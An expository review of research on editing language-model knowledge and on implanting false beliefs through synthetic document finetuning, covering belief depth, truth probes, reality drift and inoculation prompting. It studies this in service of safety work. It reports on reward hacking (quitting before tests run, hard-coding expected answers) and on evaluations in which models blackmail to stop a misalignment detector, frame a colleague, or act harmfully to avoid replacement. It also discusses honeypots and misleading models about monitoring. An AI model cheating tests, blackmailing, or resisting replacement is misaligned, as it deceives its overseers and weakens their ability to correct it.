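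An ordinary edit also lacks context. "The Space Needle is in London" could mean that someone moved the tower or that it was always there, and a sensible person would draw different conclusions in each case. They would also want to know who made the claim, but most editing methods give the model no source or evidence. Hase and colleagues add that some claims, such as 2 + 2 = 5, conflict so strongly with everything else we believe that we might not require any belief revision method to handle them.

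The problem affects RippleEdits too. Dong and colleagues point out that if two people become siblings, either could gain the other's father, depending on who adopted whom. In Cohen and colleagues' own illustration, Prince's mother should stay the same when he gets a new sibling, but one of their rules for generating questions gives a person their sibling's mother. A model that gives Prince a new mother could therefore be either damaged or reasoning quite well.

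 This doesn't excuse every failure, though. If Carminowe is Prince's sibling, then Prince is Carminowe's sibling, whatever else is true.

Hase and colleagues also built a test in which the right answer is always known. They trained a small model, with 83 million weights, on 204 million tokens about an artificial world in which some facts make others more likely. For example, where someone studied affects what job they probably have. The chance that a person has a particular job is then

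Pr(job) = Σ Pr(job | school) · Pr(school),

where the sum runs over all the schools. Suppose that 70% of San Salvador University's graduates are politicians, compared with 10% of everyone else. If an edit makes it 95% certain that someone studied there, the chance that she is a politician should be 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 67%.

The edited model nearly always gave the new school when asked. But when the new school should also have changed the most likely answer to a second question, such as the person's job, the model got that answer right only 1% of the time. So an edit can fail to change related beliefs even when it is clear how they should change. The result may not apply to better models, because this one broke basic rules of probability even before the edit. For instance, the probabilities it gave to a statement and its negation often didn't add up to 1.

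### What edits reveal about ordinary beliefs

The isolation of edited facts suggests that models store some connected facts separately when they learn them normally. Dong and colleagues give the example of a model that has been edited to name a new US president but still names the old president's wife as first lady. If the model found the first lady by looking up the president in the edited entry and then looking up his wife, the edit would have changed both answers, so it apparently has another route to her name. Similarly, Ifergan and colleagues found that changing a fact in one language often left it unchanged in others.

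This suggests that a model's ordinary beliefs may be consistent partly because the text it learned from is consistent. Textbooks, news reports and encyclopedias agree on who the president is and whom he married, so a model can learn each fact separately without contradicting itself. If new training then changed only one of those facts, the resulting contradiction could persist. The editing experiments don't show how often this happens in normal training, because they create the contradiction on purpose.

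We can infer less about ordinary beliefs from the damage to neighbouring facts, because that damage depends so heavily on the editing method. An edit like ROME's is also very unlike normal learning. According to *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025), an investigator can use its rank-one form to identify the edited layer. A successful edit also doesn't prove that the model normally stores the fact where the edit was made. Park and Jo found that edits worked across a broad range of layers, and that the best layers for editing overlapped with, but didn't exactly match, those where tracing located the fact.

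Most of these tests also left the model little room to reason before answering. Cohen and colleagues allowed it 20 tokens for each answer. A model that reasons first might write that Prince founded Paisley Park Records, and writing his name would produce the key that retrieves the edited fact. It might also detect that the edit conflicts with other information it learned, and reject the edit. So scores from short answers probably don't carry over to models that reason at length.

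Targeted weight edits are not the only cause of the isolation, however. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact alone scored 19.2% on logical generalization and LoRA scored 23.7%, hardly better than MEMIT's 18.6%. All three methods gave the model one bare fact, whereas it originally learned about presidents and their spouses from many documents that mentioned them together. A false belief might spread much further if the model learned it in the same way.

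## Implanting false beliefs with synthetic documents

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) is meant to teach a model a false claim the way it learned about presidents and their spouses, through many different texts that presuppose the claim. Researchers have one language model write tens of thousands of news articles, textbook passages and web pages set in a world where the claim is true, then train another model on them. The gravity model learned its inverse cube law this way.

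### From one description to 40,000 documents

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, set out the procedure:

1. Write a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true. In the gravity world, for example, Newton discovered the inverse cube law and published it in 1687.
2. Have a language model sum up the description as a set of key facts, and list the types of document that might mention each one.
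3. Have it turn each type into more specific ideas for documents.
4. Have it write several full documents for each idea.
5. Have it criticise and rewrite every document, to make it more realistic and more consistent with the description.
6. Fine-tune the target model on the documents as if they were more pretraining data.

The description in the first step helps with the problem Hase and colleagues raised about edits that have no right answer. The statement "Gravity follows an inverse cube law" doesn't specify whether a year on Earth is still the same length, but a description of several paragraphs can, and all the documents will then be consistent on that point.

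Slocum and colleagues added an equal number of ordinary web pages to the recipe and began each synthetic document with a short marker that the model wasn't trained to predict. Without these changes, the model tended to bring up the implanted claim in unrelated conversations.

Wang and colleagues first reported that rewriting greatly increased belief. They later found that, because of a bug, the model writing the first drafts had never received the description, so some drafts contradicted it. With the bug fixed, rewriting helped only modestly. Slocum and colleagues also found that consistency matters a lot, as does stating the claim clearly and directly, while realism matters much less. It made no difference whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none.

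Variety also matters, but mainly for questions that depend on the claim indirectly. When Slocum and colleagues replaced the 40,000 documents with 40,000 paraphrases of the description, the model did much worse on these questions but about as well on direct ones. This fits Jang and colleagues' results with invented capitals, where practice with several forms made recall more flexible. Implanting a plausible claim usually took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. Generating the full 40,000 cost around $80 per claim.

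Researchers mostly want to implant false beliefs for safety work. They build *model organisms*, which are models with a known flaw, and some flaws appear only if the model has particular beliefs about its situation. They would also like to overwrite dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, models trained on false information about hazardous topics almost always gave the false version, even when users tried to get around the models' safeguards. A third use is to set traps, called honeypots, by giving a model a false belief that would lead it to reveal any misalignment. Developers might also mislead a misaligned model about how they monitor it. Wang and colleagues point out that making the model unsure would be enough for this last purpose, but a honeypot may fail if the model recognizes it.

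Some critics object to implanting false beliefs because a model that learns its developers lie to it in training has reason to distrust everything else they tell it. In response, the researchers propose being careful with the method outside the laboratory and, if they use it on a model meant for the public, telling the model they have done so.

### Twenty-four false claims

A trap needs a belief that holds up when the model thinks about it, so Slocum and colleagues measured *belief depth*, the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like ordinary knowledge. They implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and sorted them by expected difficulty.

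| Grade | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| After the model's knowledge cutoff | 5 | A failed uprising against the Assad regime in December 2024 was swiftly crushed |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion protections in August 2022 |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete absorbs methane from the air, which seals its cracks |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

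A model's training data end at its knowledge cutoff, so the model had read nothing that contradicted claims in the first grade. The egregious claims conflict with much of what it had read. For example, with the usual gravitational constant and distances in metres, the inverse cube formula makes everything on the Earth's surface weigh about 6.4 million times less than it does. Another egregious claim was that 2 + 2 has different answers in different places, which is similar to 222 + 222 = 555.

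The researchers compared SDF with prompting and weight editing. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 system prompts (instructions that come before the conversation), each meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the best one. For weight editing, they split each description into single sentences and inserted these with AlphaEdit, the successor to ROME and MEMIT.

### Whether models use what they were taught

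Three tests measured generality, meaning whether a model uses the claim where it is relevant. One of the egregious claims was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The *downstream tasks* were practical jobs, such as writing software for a smart oven. The *causal implications* were questions about consequences of the claim that didn't mention it, such as which safety rules a commercial bakery needs. The *Fermi estimates* were rough calculations several steps removed from the claim, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long its ovens last and therefore on how hot they run.

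Prompting and SDF both did well on these tests, except that neither reliably got models to use egregious claims in practical tasks. AlphaEdit mostly failed. One of the subtle claims was that a fictional Dr. Elena Marconi discovered in 2018 that traders unconsciously favour prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. When asked how much tuition northeastern universities earn from programmes that combine psychology and finance, the SDF model attributed the programmes' growth partly to this discovery and cited a made-up hedge fund that had profited from it.

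Although the documents were all in English, the models endorsed the false claims just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. By contrast, the edits that Ifergan and colleagues made to BLOOM rarely carried over to languages with a different script. The models differ, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that whether edited facts stay isolated depends a lot on how researchers insert them.

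The scores need some care. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each response fit the false claim or the true one, and the researchers left out the ambiguous responses. If *F* responses fit the false claim and *T* fit the true one, the score is

*F* / (*F* + *T*).

Suppose that out of 100 Fermi estimates, 30 rely on the false claim, 10 rely on the true one and 60 mention neither. The score counts only the 40 that rely on either claim, so it is 75%, even though the false claim affected fewer than a third of the answers. In the test of causal implications, the judge generally counted silence as siding with the truth, so those scores are more conservative. The unmodified model also scored high on events after the cutoff, because the researchers had started from surprising real events and the false versions, in which nothing surprising happened, seemed more likely.

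### Whether the beliefs survive pressure

Beliefs implanted through SDF were more robust than prompted ones when the researchers challenged them. In one test, they told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The SDF models hardly changed their answers. The one with the Kansas claim still said that the amendment had passed with 52% of the vote, while the prompted model, given the same warning, correctly said that voters had defeated it.

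In another test, the researchers showed the model a text containing the claim, told it that a different language model with some false beliefs had written it, and asked what was false. The SDF model with the Kansas claim gave a confused objection to a detail about when an abortion ban took effect, then repeated that the amendment had passed. SDF models usually missed the false claim, except when it was egregious.

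The third test was a debate in which Claude argued against the claim for four turns. SDF models mostly held their position and sometimes tried to persuade Claude, while prompted models often gave in. But Claude argued weakly, at least in the Kansas debate that Slocum and colleagues published. It objected that such a narrow result couldn't have had such quick legal effects, though the two are compatible, and it never mentioned that 59% of voters had rejected the amendment. When a simulated web search returned a full account of the true events, the SDF models' belief fell substantially. But a full account of the false events moved the unmodified model about as far in the other direction, so the models may defer to whatever a search returns.

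Longer reasoning made almost no difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and had it think critically for up to 30 steps or for an imaginary working day. It kept the false beliefs, even the egregious ones. It switched sides between the start and end of its reasoning in no more than 10% of cases. In the cake example, its reasoning mentioned that 350°F is common advice, but its final answer was still 450°F.

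The experiment limited reasoning to 1,200 tokens because beyond that the model only repeated itself. Today's models can reason productively for far longer, and developers may have trained some of them to question their own assumptions. The experiment therefore shows that an ability to reason doesn't make a model check its beliefs, but it didn't test a model that had learned to check them.

### What the activations show

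Slocum and colleagues also used truth probes, which are classifiers meant to distinguish true statements from false ones using a model's activations. After SDF, probes trained on ordinary statements generally classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, except for the most egregious claims. Prompting produced the same result, even though prompted models abandon the claim as soon as someone challenges them. These probes therefore can't distinguish a firm belief from one that disappears when challenged.

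They therefore built a harder test. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects they hadn't touched. Then they trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. They called this an *adversarial* probe because its training included implanted falsehoods labelled as false. Because some of the implanted claims were true, the probe couldn't succeed just by recognizing which claims came from synthetic documents.

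These probes caught most of the false claims, but they missed all of those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. The misses on later events are unsurprising, since nothing the model had read contradicted those claims. The other three are more interesting because the model had read the truth about those events in pretraining, yet the researchers found no single direction in its activations that marked the implanted version as false.

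Even when an adversarial probe flags a claim, the model may still believe it. Slocum and colleagues broke one such probe down into simpler features. Some respond to false statements, but others respond to hypothetical scenarios or to whether something is normal. The synthetic documents used words like "surprising" much more often than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may partly have been detecting the word choices of the model that wrote them.

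### The two laws of gravity

The gravity model's split between solving problems and criticising texts resembles one that Wang and colleagues had already seen in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from a different developer. After training on documents about cubic gravity, Haiku also used the false law in physics problems. But when shown descriptions of both worlds and asked which was more likely to be real, it chose the inverse square law.

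The wording of the test can't fully explain the gravity model's answer. Telling a model that a text contains false beliefs and asking what they are does push it to find some, and a law of gravity is an obvious target. But the Kansas model got the same instruction and didn't give up its main claim, so the gravity model must also have had some knowledge to correct the text with. A useful control would be to have the gravity model criticise a text containing the *true* law under the same instruction. If it rejected that too, its original answer would be better evidence of its obedience than of its beliefs.

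The most likely explanation is that training on the documents added the false law without removing the true one, just as a correction can miss an old belief. The model need not have secretly doubted the false law. When a physics problem requires a formula, the model uses the one from its recent training. A request to find errors resembles the many pretraining texts that correct scientific mistakes, and those texts contain the right law. Even small changes in context had an effect. For example, a model was sometimes better at finding the error in its answer when told that someone else had written it than when told the answer was its own.

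### Which predictions about competence hold up

The first of the three predictions from the earlier argument about 222 + 222 = 555 was that falsehoods that conflict with much of what a model knows should be fragile. The results on plausibility support this. Egregious claims were the ones that failed under criticism, and the standard probes often still classified them as false. Slocum and colleagues also measured the probability the unmodified model gave each false claim in a multiple-choice question. This probability predicted how well the claim could be implanted, explaining about 60% of the variation between claims on most tests.

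That support is partial, because the researchers didn't count connections or match the claims by how often the true version appeared in pretraining. The reasoning experiment also counts against one version of the prediction, that contradictions undermine a belief whenever a model reasons at length about it. If that were right, Qwen's belief in the egregious claims should have weakened as it reasoned for longer, and it didn't.

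The results also fit the second prediction, that a falsehood with few connections should be stable even in a very capable model. Across models with 1 to 72 billion weights, larger ones believed the implanted claims at least as much as smaller ones, and the method worked best on GPT-4.1, the most capable model in the study. But all these models are now old, and nobody gave them the same further training afterwards to see which beliefs would last.

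There is less evidence for the third prediction, that a model may keep stating a falsehood that no longer affects what it does. Models did use egregious claims less than other claims in practical tasks, but the gravity model did roughly the opposite, acting on a law it would call false.

### Documents that warn against themselves

More capable models might notice that their training documents are fake, so Slocum and colleagues tested whether this would protect them from adopting false beliefs. They put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. The notice weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the rest, even though the model could easily tell that the documents were untrustworthy when asked about them.

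In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python programming. They generated documents that treated each claim as true, then added several sentences at the beginning and end of each document saying that the story was fabricated and that nobody should believe it. They trained Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large model from 2026, on the documents for one claim at a time, and asked it 50 questions about that claim.

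| What the model received | Average belief in the claims |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5% |
| Training on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Training on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Documents with warnings, in the prompt only | 15.3% |

The warnings prevented only about 4% of the increase. The model understood the warnings, since it mostly rejected the claims when it read the same documents in a prompt. Belief rose to a similar level even when warnings came immediately before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim. In a smaller model, belief rose from 12% to over 97% even when the claims were labelled as fiction or as having a 3% chance of being true.

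Two changes did reduce belief. Adding the true version of events, such as the name of the sprinter who really won, brought it down to 39.9%. Belief fell much further when the documents put the negation inside the claim, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", and treated the story as a myth. It was then 0% for one of the two claims tested and 7% for the other.

The 7% is itself a small case of compartmentalization. The documents said that Brennan Holloway, an invented man, is *not* a dentist. The model denied that he was one when asked an open question, but sometimes wrote "dentist" when asked to fill in a blank, presumably because it had seen his name near that word so often. When the researchers stopped training the model to predict words related to dentistry, the rate fell to 1.6%.

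To explain the main result, Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model could learn the documents without believing them. They trained a model on documents that said Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015 and were full of warnings, together with answers to 150 questions in which the model denied the eruption. The model learned both, and it predicted new documents of the same kind as well as a model trained without the denials (both had a loss of 1.12). When they removed the denials and kept training on the documents, the model's belief in the eruption rose quickly.

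A model can fit these documents in at least two ways, with or without believing the claim, and prediction error doesn't favour either. Training still tends to produce belief. Mayne and colleagues describe this as an inductive bias towards representing the claims as true, but say they don't know where it comes from. Their result confirms that a training method that scores each prediction separately can leave a model asserting something that every one of its training documents denies.

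If models always learned this way, they should believe that Harry Potter is real. One difference is that many ordinary documents describe him as a character in a book. In an informal experiment, Mayne and colleagues mixed documents supporting a claim with an equal number that negated it within the sentence, and models followed the negations for the more outlandish claims. They also did rough checks with retracted scientific papers, which often carry only a short notice at the top. In some cases, a model repeated a paper's conclusions when asked about the subject, but identified the paper as retracted when asked about the paper itself. The training data may also have included uncorrected copies of the papers, so the evidence is inconclusive. Still, one would expect to find this kind of split in models that nobody has tampered with.

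The effect also extends to how models behave. One model became misaligned after training on examples of bad behaviour that came with warnings not to imitate them, but other models did not.

### Believing or playing a believer

A model may pass all of these tests by playing the part of a believer, which is Norby's point about the man with the gold tooth. In an independent replication of the work by Wang and colleagues, a researcher told Llama 3.3 70B to pretend that a false claim about honey spoiling was true. Nobody would say that this model believed the claim, yet it scored 100% on all four of Wang and colleagues' main tests, higher than a model fine-tuned on 10,000 documents about honey. It still scored 100%, or nearly, with additional instructions meant to expose the pretence.

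One critic compared SDF models to party members in the Soviet Union, who learned what the newspapers said and repeated it on the right occasions. One of Wang's co-authors replied that the training uses documents that look like web pages and doesn't teach the chatbot to recite anything, yet the chatbot turns out to hold the beliefs as well. It still gives the implanted answer when it is told that it has been trained on falsehoods and asked for the truth. This is a fair reply to the idea that the model has learned a script, but the model could still be playing a role that it has no reason to drop.

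Slocum and colleagues tried three ways of telling pretence from implanted belief. They told a model to pretend, and then to scrutinize its own reasoning. Its scores dropped sharply, while the SDF models' scores hardly changed. The honey experiment suggests that the drop depends on the wording, because the model in that experiment kept up the pretence.

In their second approach, they wrote scenarios in which a wrong answer would cause real harm, assuming that a model trained to be harmless would then stop pretending. For the subtle claims and those about events before the cutoff, the pretending model went along with the falsehood much less often than the SDF model did. This is probably the best behavioural evidence that SDF does more than give the model a role to play. But the assumption may not hold, because the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 has complied with harmful requests in a test scenario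 that it described as fictional in its written reasoning.

The third approach was to train a model to pretend. They fine-tuned it on conversations that began with a system prompt that gave the false description, stated that it was false, and instructed the model to act as if it were true. Once they removed that prompt, the model no longer showed the belief. They suggest the training changed a part of the model that handles role-play and left its ordinary beliefs alone. If that's right, the beliefs that SDF produces must be something other than role-play.

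A simpler explanation, however, is that the false description in the prompt may have caused the contextual shadowing that Park and colleagues found with invented news, which involved no pretending. Mayne and colleagues saw something similar in a short experiment. They put a paragraph describing the claim before each document but didn't train the model to predict that paragraph, and the model didn't come to believe the claim at all. One could separate the two explanations by training a model to pretend without describing the claim in the prompt.

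Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to use this dependence on the prompt to avoid training a separate model for each false claim. They fine-tuned one model on documents about thousands of false claims, with each document's claim stated in a marked place in the prompt, so that the model would believe any new claim put there. They counted a response only if it acted on the claim without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions about claims it had never seen, Qwen3-8B's rate of such responses rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. It was less robust than ordinary SDF models when a user pushed back.

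Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs of private disbelief. They used the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words a model's activations are pushing it towards, including words it never writes, and counted how often words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared. In the original model, a false claim in the prompt produced many of these words. An SDF model's implanted claim produced about as few as a true statement did, and so did claims in the prompt of their new model.

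This is the most direct reply to the objection so far, since we might expect a model that was only playing along to register somewhere that the claim was false. But a model absorbed in its role might not, and a model could represent falsehood in a form unrelated to those words. The experiment also used a small model. Sutradhar and Roger report that such models often act as if they believed an ordinary prompt, which makes them poor subjects for testing the method in audits. When they also rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt, its scores rose, but they warn that training on what they were measuring makes those scores harder to trust.

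Smith and colleagues point out that checking whether SDF has worked is much like checking whether an untouched model believes something, and that role-play and context complicate both. They suspect that whether a belief holds across contexts depends mostly on what it is about, not on how the model got it.

Under the operational definition, a model that acted on a claim in every possible context would believe it, even if we suspected it of pretending. The objection that a model is only pretending matters because the tests may have missed a context in which it would stop acting on the claim. One proposal is to train the model to reveal any pretense if it can. Researchers would implant 100 false claims, teach the model to label 50 of them as false, and see whether it could then identify the other 50. A model that had kept track of the truth all along should learn this quickly. The adversarial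 probes are a limited version of this test that trains a simple classifier instead of the model, and only the most plausible implanted claims went undetected.

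## What an implanted belief changes beyond itself

Belief-depth tests cover the implanted claim and what follows from it. They don't show how implanting the claim affected the model's other beliefs, or whether the claim will influence what the model learns later. Both matter in safety work. An auditor who implants a false belief to see how a model behaves wants everything else about the model to stay the same, while a developer might implant a belief in order to influence what the model learns in later training.

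### Telling real things from invented ones

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, found that SDF can make a model worse at telling real things from invented ones, including things that have nothing to do with the documents. They call this *reality drift*. To measure it, they give the model a question and the start of an answer, such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is", and read the probabilities of the two possible next words. (Tavoxidine is a name they made up.) In its simplest form, the model's degree of belief that an entity *e* is real is

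*b*(*e*) = Pr("real") / (Pr("real") + Pr("fictional")),

averaged over several wordings and system prompts. The separation is then

*S* = (mean of *b* over real entities) − (mean of *b* over fictional entities),

and reality drift is the amount by which *S* falls during training. If training only made the word "real" more likely after every question, both means would rise and the subtraction would cancel most of the change.

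The researchers used about 150 people, places, companies, AI systems and objects. Some are real, such as Marie Curie, and some are famous fictions, such as Narnia. The rest are invented names, such as Orrenhaus Labs, which the researchers searched for on the web to check that they didn't belong to anything real.

In one experiment, researchers implanted five of the false claims from Mayne and colleagues' study, including Ed Sheeran's Olympic gold medal, in separate copies of Qwen3-14B. Average belief in the claims rose from 9.8% to 92.8%, while the gap between the mean probabilities the model gave to real and made-up entities being real fell from 87.3 to 67.4 percentage points. The mean for made-up entities rose from 5.6% to 18.5%, so the mean for real ones must have fallen from about 93% to 86%. Documents about AI systems with hidden habits had a much larger effect on the same model, lowering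 the gap to 31.4 points and raising the probability it gave to Harry Potter being real from 1% to 55%.

Sutradhar and Roger found the same problem in 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each trained on a single false claim. The average separation between real and invented entities fell from 0.94 to 0.62. In these models, the whole loss came from the invented entities, whose mean rose from about 1% to 34%. Famous fictions were hardly affected. Perhaps the models learned that an unfamiliar name usually belongs to something real, since SDF documents are full of such names and present them all as real.

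These figures come from a forced choice between two words, and a model may do better when it writes its own answer. In a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, training on documents about one hidden habit raised the mean for famous fictions from 4.7% to 39.8% on the forced choice. When Nutter and colleagues had the model's own answers judged instead, the figure was 2% both before and after training. So a model with reality drift doesn't necessarily believe, by the operational definition, that Harry Potter is real. The drift may also be confined to certain contexts.

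### Why the damage spreads

Most SDF experiments start from a finished assistant. Nutter and colleagues suspect that the documents then interfere with what the model learned in post-training, the stage that turned it into an assistant, and they tested this with a method they call *grafting*. They train the raw pretrained model on the documents, record how its weights change, and add the same change to the finished assistant:

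θ<sub>graft</sub> = θ<sub>assistant</sub> + (θ<sub>pretrained + documents</sub> − θ<sub>pretrained</sub>),

where each θ stands for all the weights of a model. With the five false claims, this cut the loss of separation from 19.9 points to 6.8, and average belief in the claims was still 81.8%. The slightly weaker belief doesn't explain the improvement. When the researchers stopped ordinary SDF early, at 84.2% belief, separation was only 60.3 points.

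They also trained a pretrained model on documents about a hidden habit, then gave it a short post-training. It came to believe in the entities from the documents, but its mean score for other made-up entities was only 5 points higher than that of a model that had never seen the documents. The masked marker that Slocum and colleagues put at the start of each document also removed most of the drift, but it weakened the behaviour the documents were meant to teach. So reality drift seems to depend mostly on how and when researchers train the model, and a model can hold a false belief without much drift.

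Another study tested whether implanting a false belief changes how a model separates true and false statements in general. A researcher trained three copies of Llama 3 8B, each on one egregious claim: false instructions for baking cakes, a dwarf planet that doesn't exist, or sums whose answers depend on where you are. The researcher then used a truth probe to rate 40 simple statements, such as "The Great Wall of China is in China". The average gap between the probe's ratings of true and false statements was 0.88 before training and 0.78, 0.73 and 0.67 in the three trained copies. Fitting a new probe to each trained copy didn't remove the effect.

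The controls make it unclear how much of this drop the falsehoods caused. Two datasets without implanted falsehoods left the gap at 0.88 and 0.89, which suggests that the falsehoods were responsible. But a mathematics dataset lowered it to 0.75, nearly as much as the false claims did on average, so a large change in subject matter might explain much of the drop.

The same study found that a model could adopt a belief without adopting what follows from it. In the copy trained on false baking instructions, the probe's rating of the false claim rose by 0.38, but its average rating of 20 statements that the claim should have made more likely fell by 0.02. For the claim about sums, the average rating of such statements rose by 0.16. The samples are small, but the findings fit the results on knowledge edits, where adding a new fact often failed to update the facts it implied and damaged neighbouring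 ones.

### Inoculation prompting

A belief might also change what a model learns from later training. During reinforcement learning (training by reward), some models learn to *reward hack*, meaning they get a high score without doing the task, for example by making a program quit before the tests can run. Models that learn this sometimes also start to behave badly in unrelated situations, which is a case of emergent misalignment.

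*Inoculation prompting*, which two groups introduced in October 2025, is meant to prevent this by asking for the bad behaviour during training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of reward hacking, but changed the prompts to request code that passes the given tests and fails on other inputs. The models then learned less of the unwanted behaviour. The prompts that drew out the behaviour most strongly before training tended to work best.

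For their simplest example in *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) used two harmless habits. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. A model trained this way normally learns both habits. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English once the instruction was removed, but still often used capitals.

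Tan and colleagues think this works because the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. This resembles the contextual shadowing that Park and colleagues found with invented news. The same technique greatly reduced emergent misalignment when the training prompts said "You are a malicious, evil assistant", although some other system prompts could still bring out the misalignment.

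The method works only if developers control the prompts in the training they are worried about, and asking a model to reward hack can make it learn to do so faster. A prompt also has little room for a complicated set of beliefs. It would be more convenient to teach a model beforehand that reward hacking is acceptable, and have that belief protect it in later training.

### Fifty-six thousand documents in praise of reward hacking

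Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested this on Llama 3.3 70B. They generated about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, set in a world where reward hacking is good because it helps developers find and fix flaws in their tests. One is a magazine article dated 2035 about the "Cooperative Debugging Paradigm", an invented school of thought that treats the loopholes AI systems find as valuable information. They mixed the documents with an equal number of ordinary ones and used the masked marker.

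The belief took hold by the usual standards. The trained model endorsed the belief more than the original model did when asked about it directly, when given practical tasks, when asked about the belief's consequences, and when told that its training had been false. It also held up better in a debate. When shown examples of reward hacking from the later training, including ones presented as its own work, it approved of them more than the original model did.

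Models with and without this belief then attempted 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so an honest solution would fail. The prompt described how to cheat, either by exiting before the tests ran or by writing in the expected answers. By the end, the models that learned to cheat did so almost every time.

Jose and Stastny measured misalignment by averaging ten scores. Eight came from an automated auditor that put each model through 101 scenarios. The ninth was how often a model misbehaved when it could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system that detects misalignment, and the tenth was how often it framed a colleague for breaking financial rules.

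In four separate training runs, reward hackers trained on the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while in five runs without the documents they scored between 0.25 and 0.36. So the belief meant to protect the models was associated with more misalignment. Of the 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, only the actual division gives such a large difference in averages, so *p* = 1/126, or about 0.008.

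Inoculation prompting did work in this setting. One version of the prompt said that hacking would help the developers understand their tests and was "helpful, aligned behavior in this case". Models trained with inoculation prompts learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that never learned to. (The method may not be reliable everywhere, since Jose and Stastny mention another group that found no measurable benefit from it.) Much the same framing therefore protected models against misalignment when it appeared in the training prompt, but not when they had learned it from documents.

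However, the documents also increased misalignment before any reinforcement learning. Almost all of the increase came from the blackmail scenario, where the score rose from about 0 to 0.9, and the researchers aren't sure why. The table leaves out this scenario, which alone would add 0.09 to the average of ten scores.

| Training | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to reward hack | Rise |
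|---|---|---|---|
| Without the documents | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| With the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

The rise was about four times as large with the documents. Most of it came from reward hacking, since models given the documents reached a score of only 0.334 when they were trained on a version of the problems where cheating was impossible. The result is quite convincing for this model and these problems, but Llama 3.3 70B is an old model, and 200 million tokens is tiny compared with its pretraining.

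### Adding an association or overriding one

Jose and Stastny's explanation is that SDF can add a new association to a model but does not easily override an old one. Pretraining presumably taught the model to associate reward hacking with bad AI systems. The documents changed what the model said about reward hacking, but the old association still determined what else it learned when it started to cheat.

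They tested half of this with a positive control. They generated about 19,000 documents describing a world where AI systems that reward hack also tend to be consequentialists, who judge actions by their results. The original model did not strongly associate the two, and learning to reward hack barely changed how often it gave consequentialist reasons in answers to ethical questions. A model trained on the documents gave such reasons much more often after it learned to reward hack. So beliefs from documents can affect later learning, even in the same model and with the same coding problems.

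The control shows that SDF can influence later training, but the two sets of documents differed in more than whether they had to overcome an old association. The documents about consequentialism describe what reward hackers are like, while the others argue that reward hacking is good. A closer match to the consequentialism documents would be documents reporting that AI systems that reward hack tend to be honest and kind otherwise.

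The documents' failure to override the old association also can't explain the whole result. If they had left it in place, reward hacking should have caused about as much misalignment with the documents as without them. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the association. This is plausible, because an article that defends reward hacking has to keep mentioning its supposed link to misalignment. In Mayne and colleagues' experiments, a model sometimes called an invented man a dentist after reading many times that he wasn't one. Something similar might have happened here, though nobody has tested it.

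Another possible explanation is that the documents did not endorse what the models did. The magazine article praises AI systems that find loopholes *and report them*, and contrasts this with exploiting them silently. In the coding problems, the models cheated without reporting it. A model could therefore have fully believed the article and still considered its own behaviour bad. The model's approval of its own cheating counts against this explanation, but documents that defended the two actual cheats would make a fairer test.

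### Documents that did steer later training

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained models on synthetic documents discussing a model spec, which is a developer's description of how its model should behave and why. This training came after pretraining but before the fine-tuning that teaches good behaviour through examples.

In the simplest experiment, two copies of Llama 3.1 8B were given documents that explained the same cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie, in different ways. One set attributed them to a liking for affordable things, and the other to a liking for American things. Both copies were then fine-tuned on the same conversations expressing those preferences. The first went on to prefer cheaper options in areas like art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.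 The conversations were consistent with either value, so the documents determined which one each copy learned.

They also tried the method on AI agents that discover they may be replaced and have a chance to do something harmful to prevent it. The documents explained, among other things, why fear of being shut down can distort judgement. Combining the documents with fine-tuning on simple conversations reduced the rate of harmful behaviour from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on conversations that included written reasoning, without the documents, reduced the rate to 48% in Qwen2.5-32B and 14% in Qwen3-32B. With much more fine-tuning data, however, this alternative matched the combined method in Qwen3-32B.

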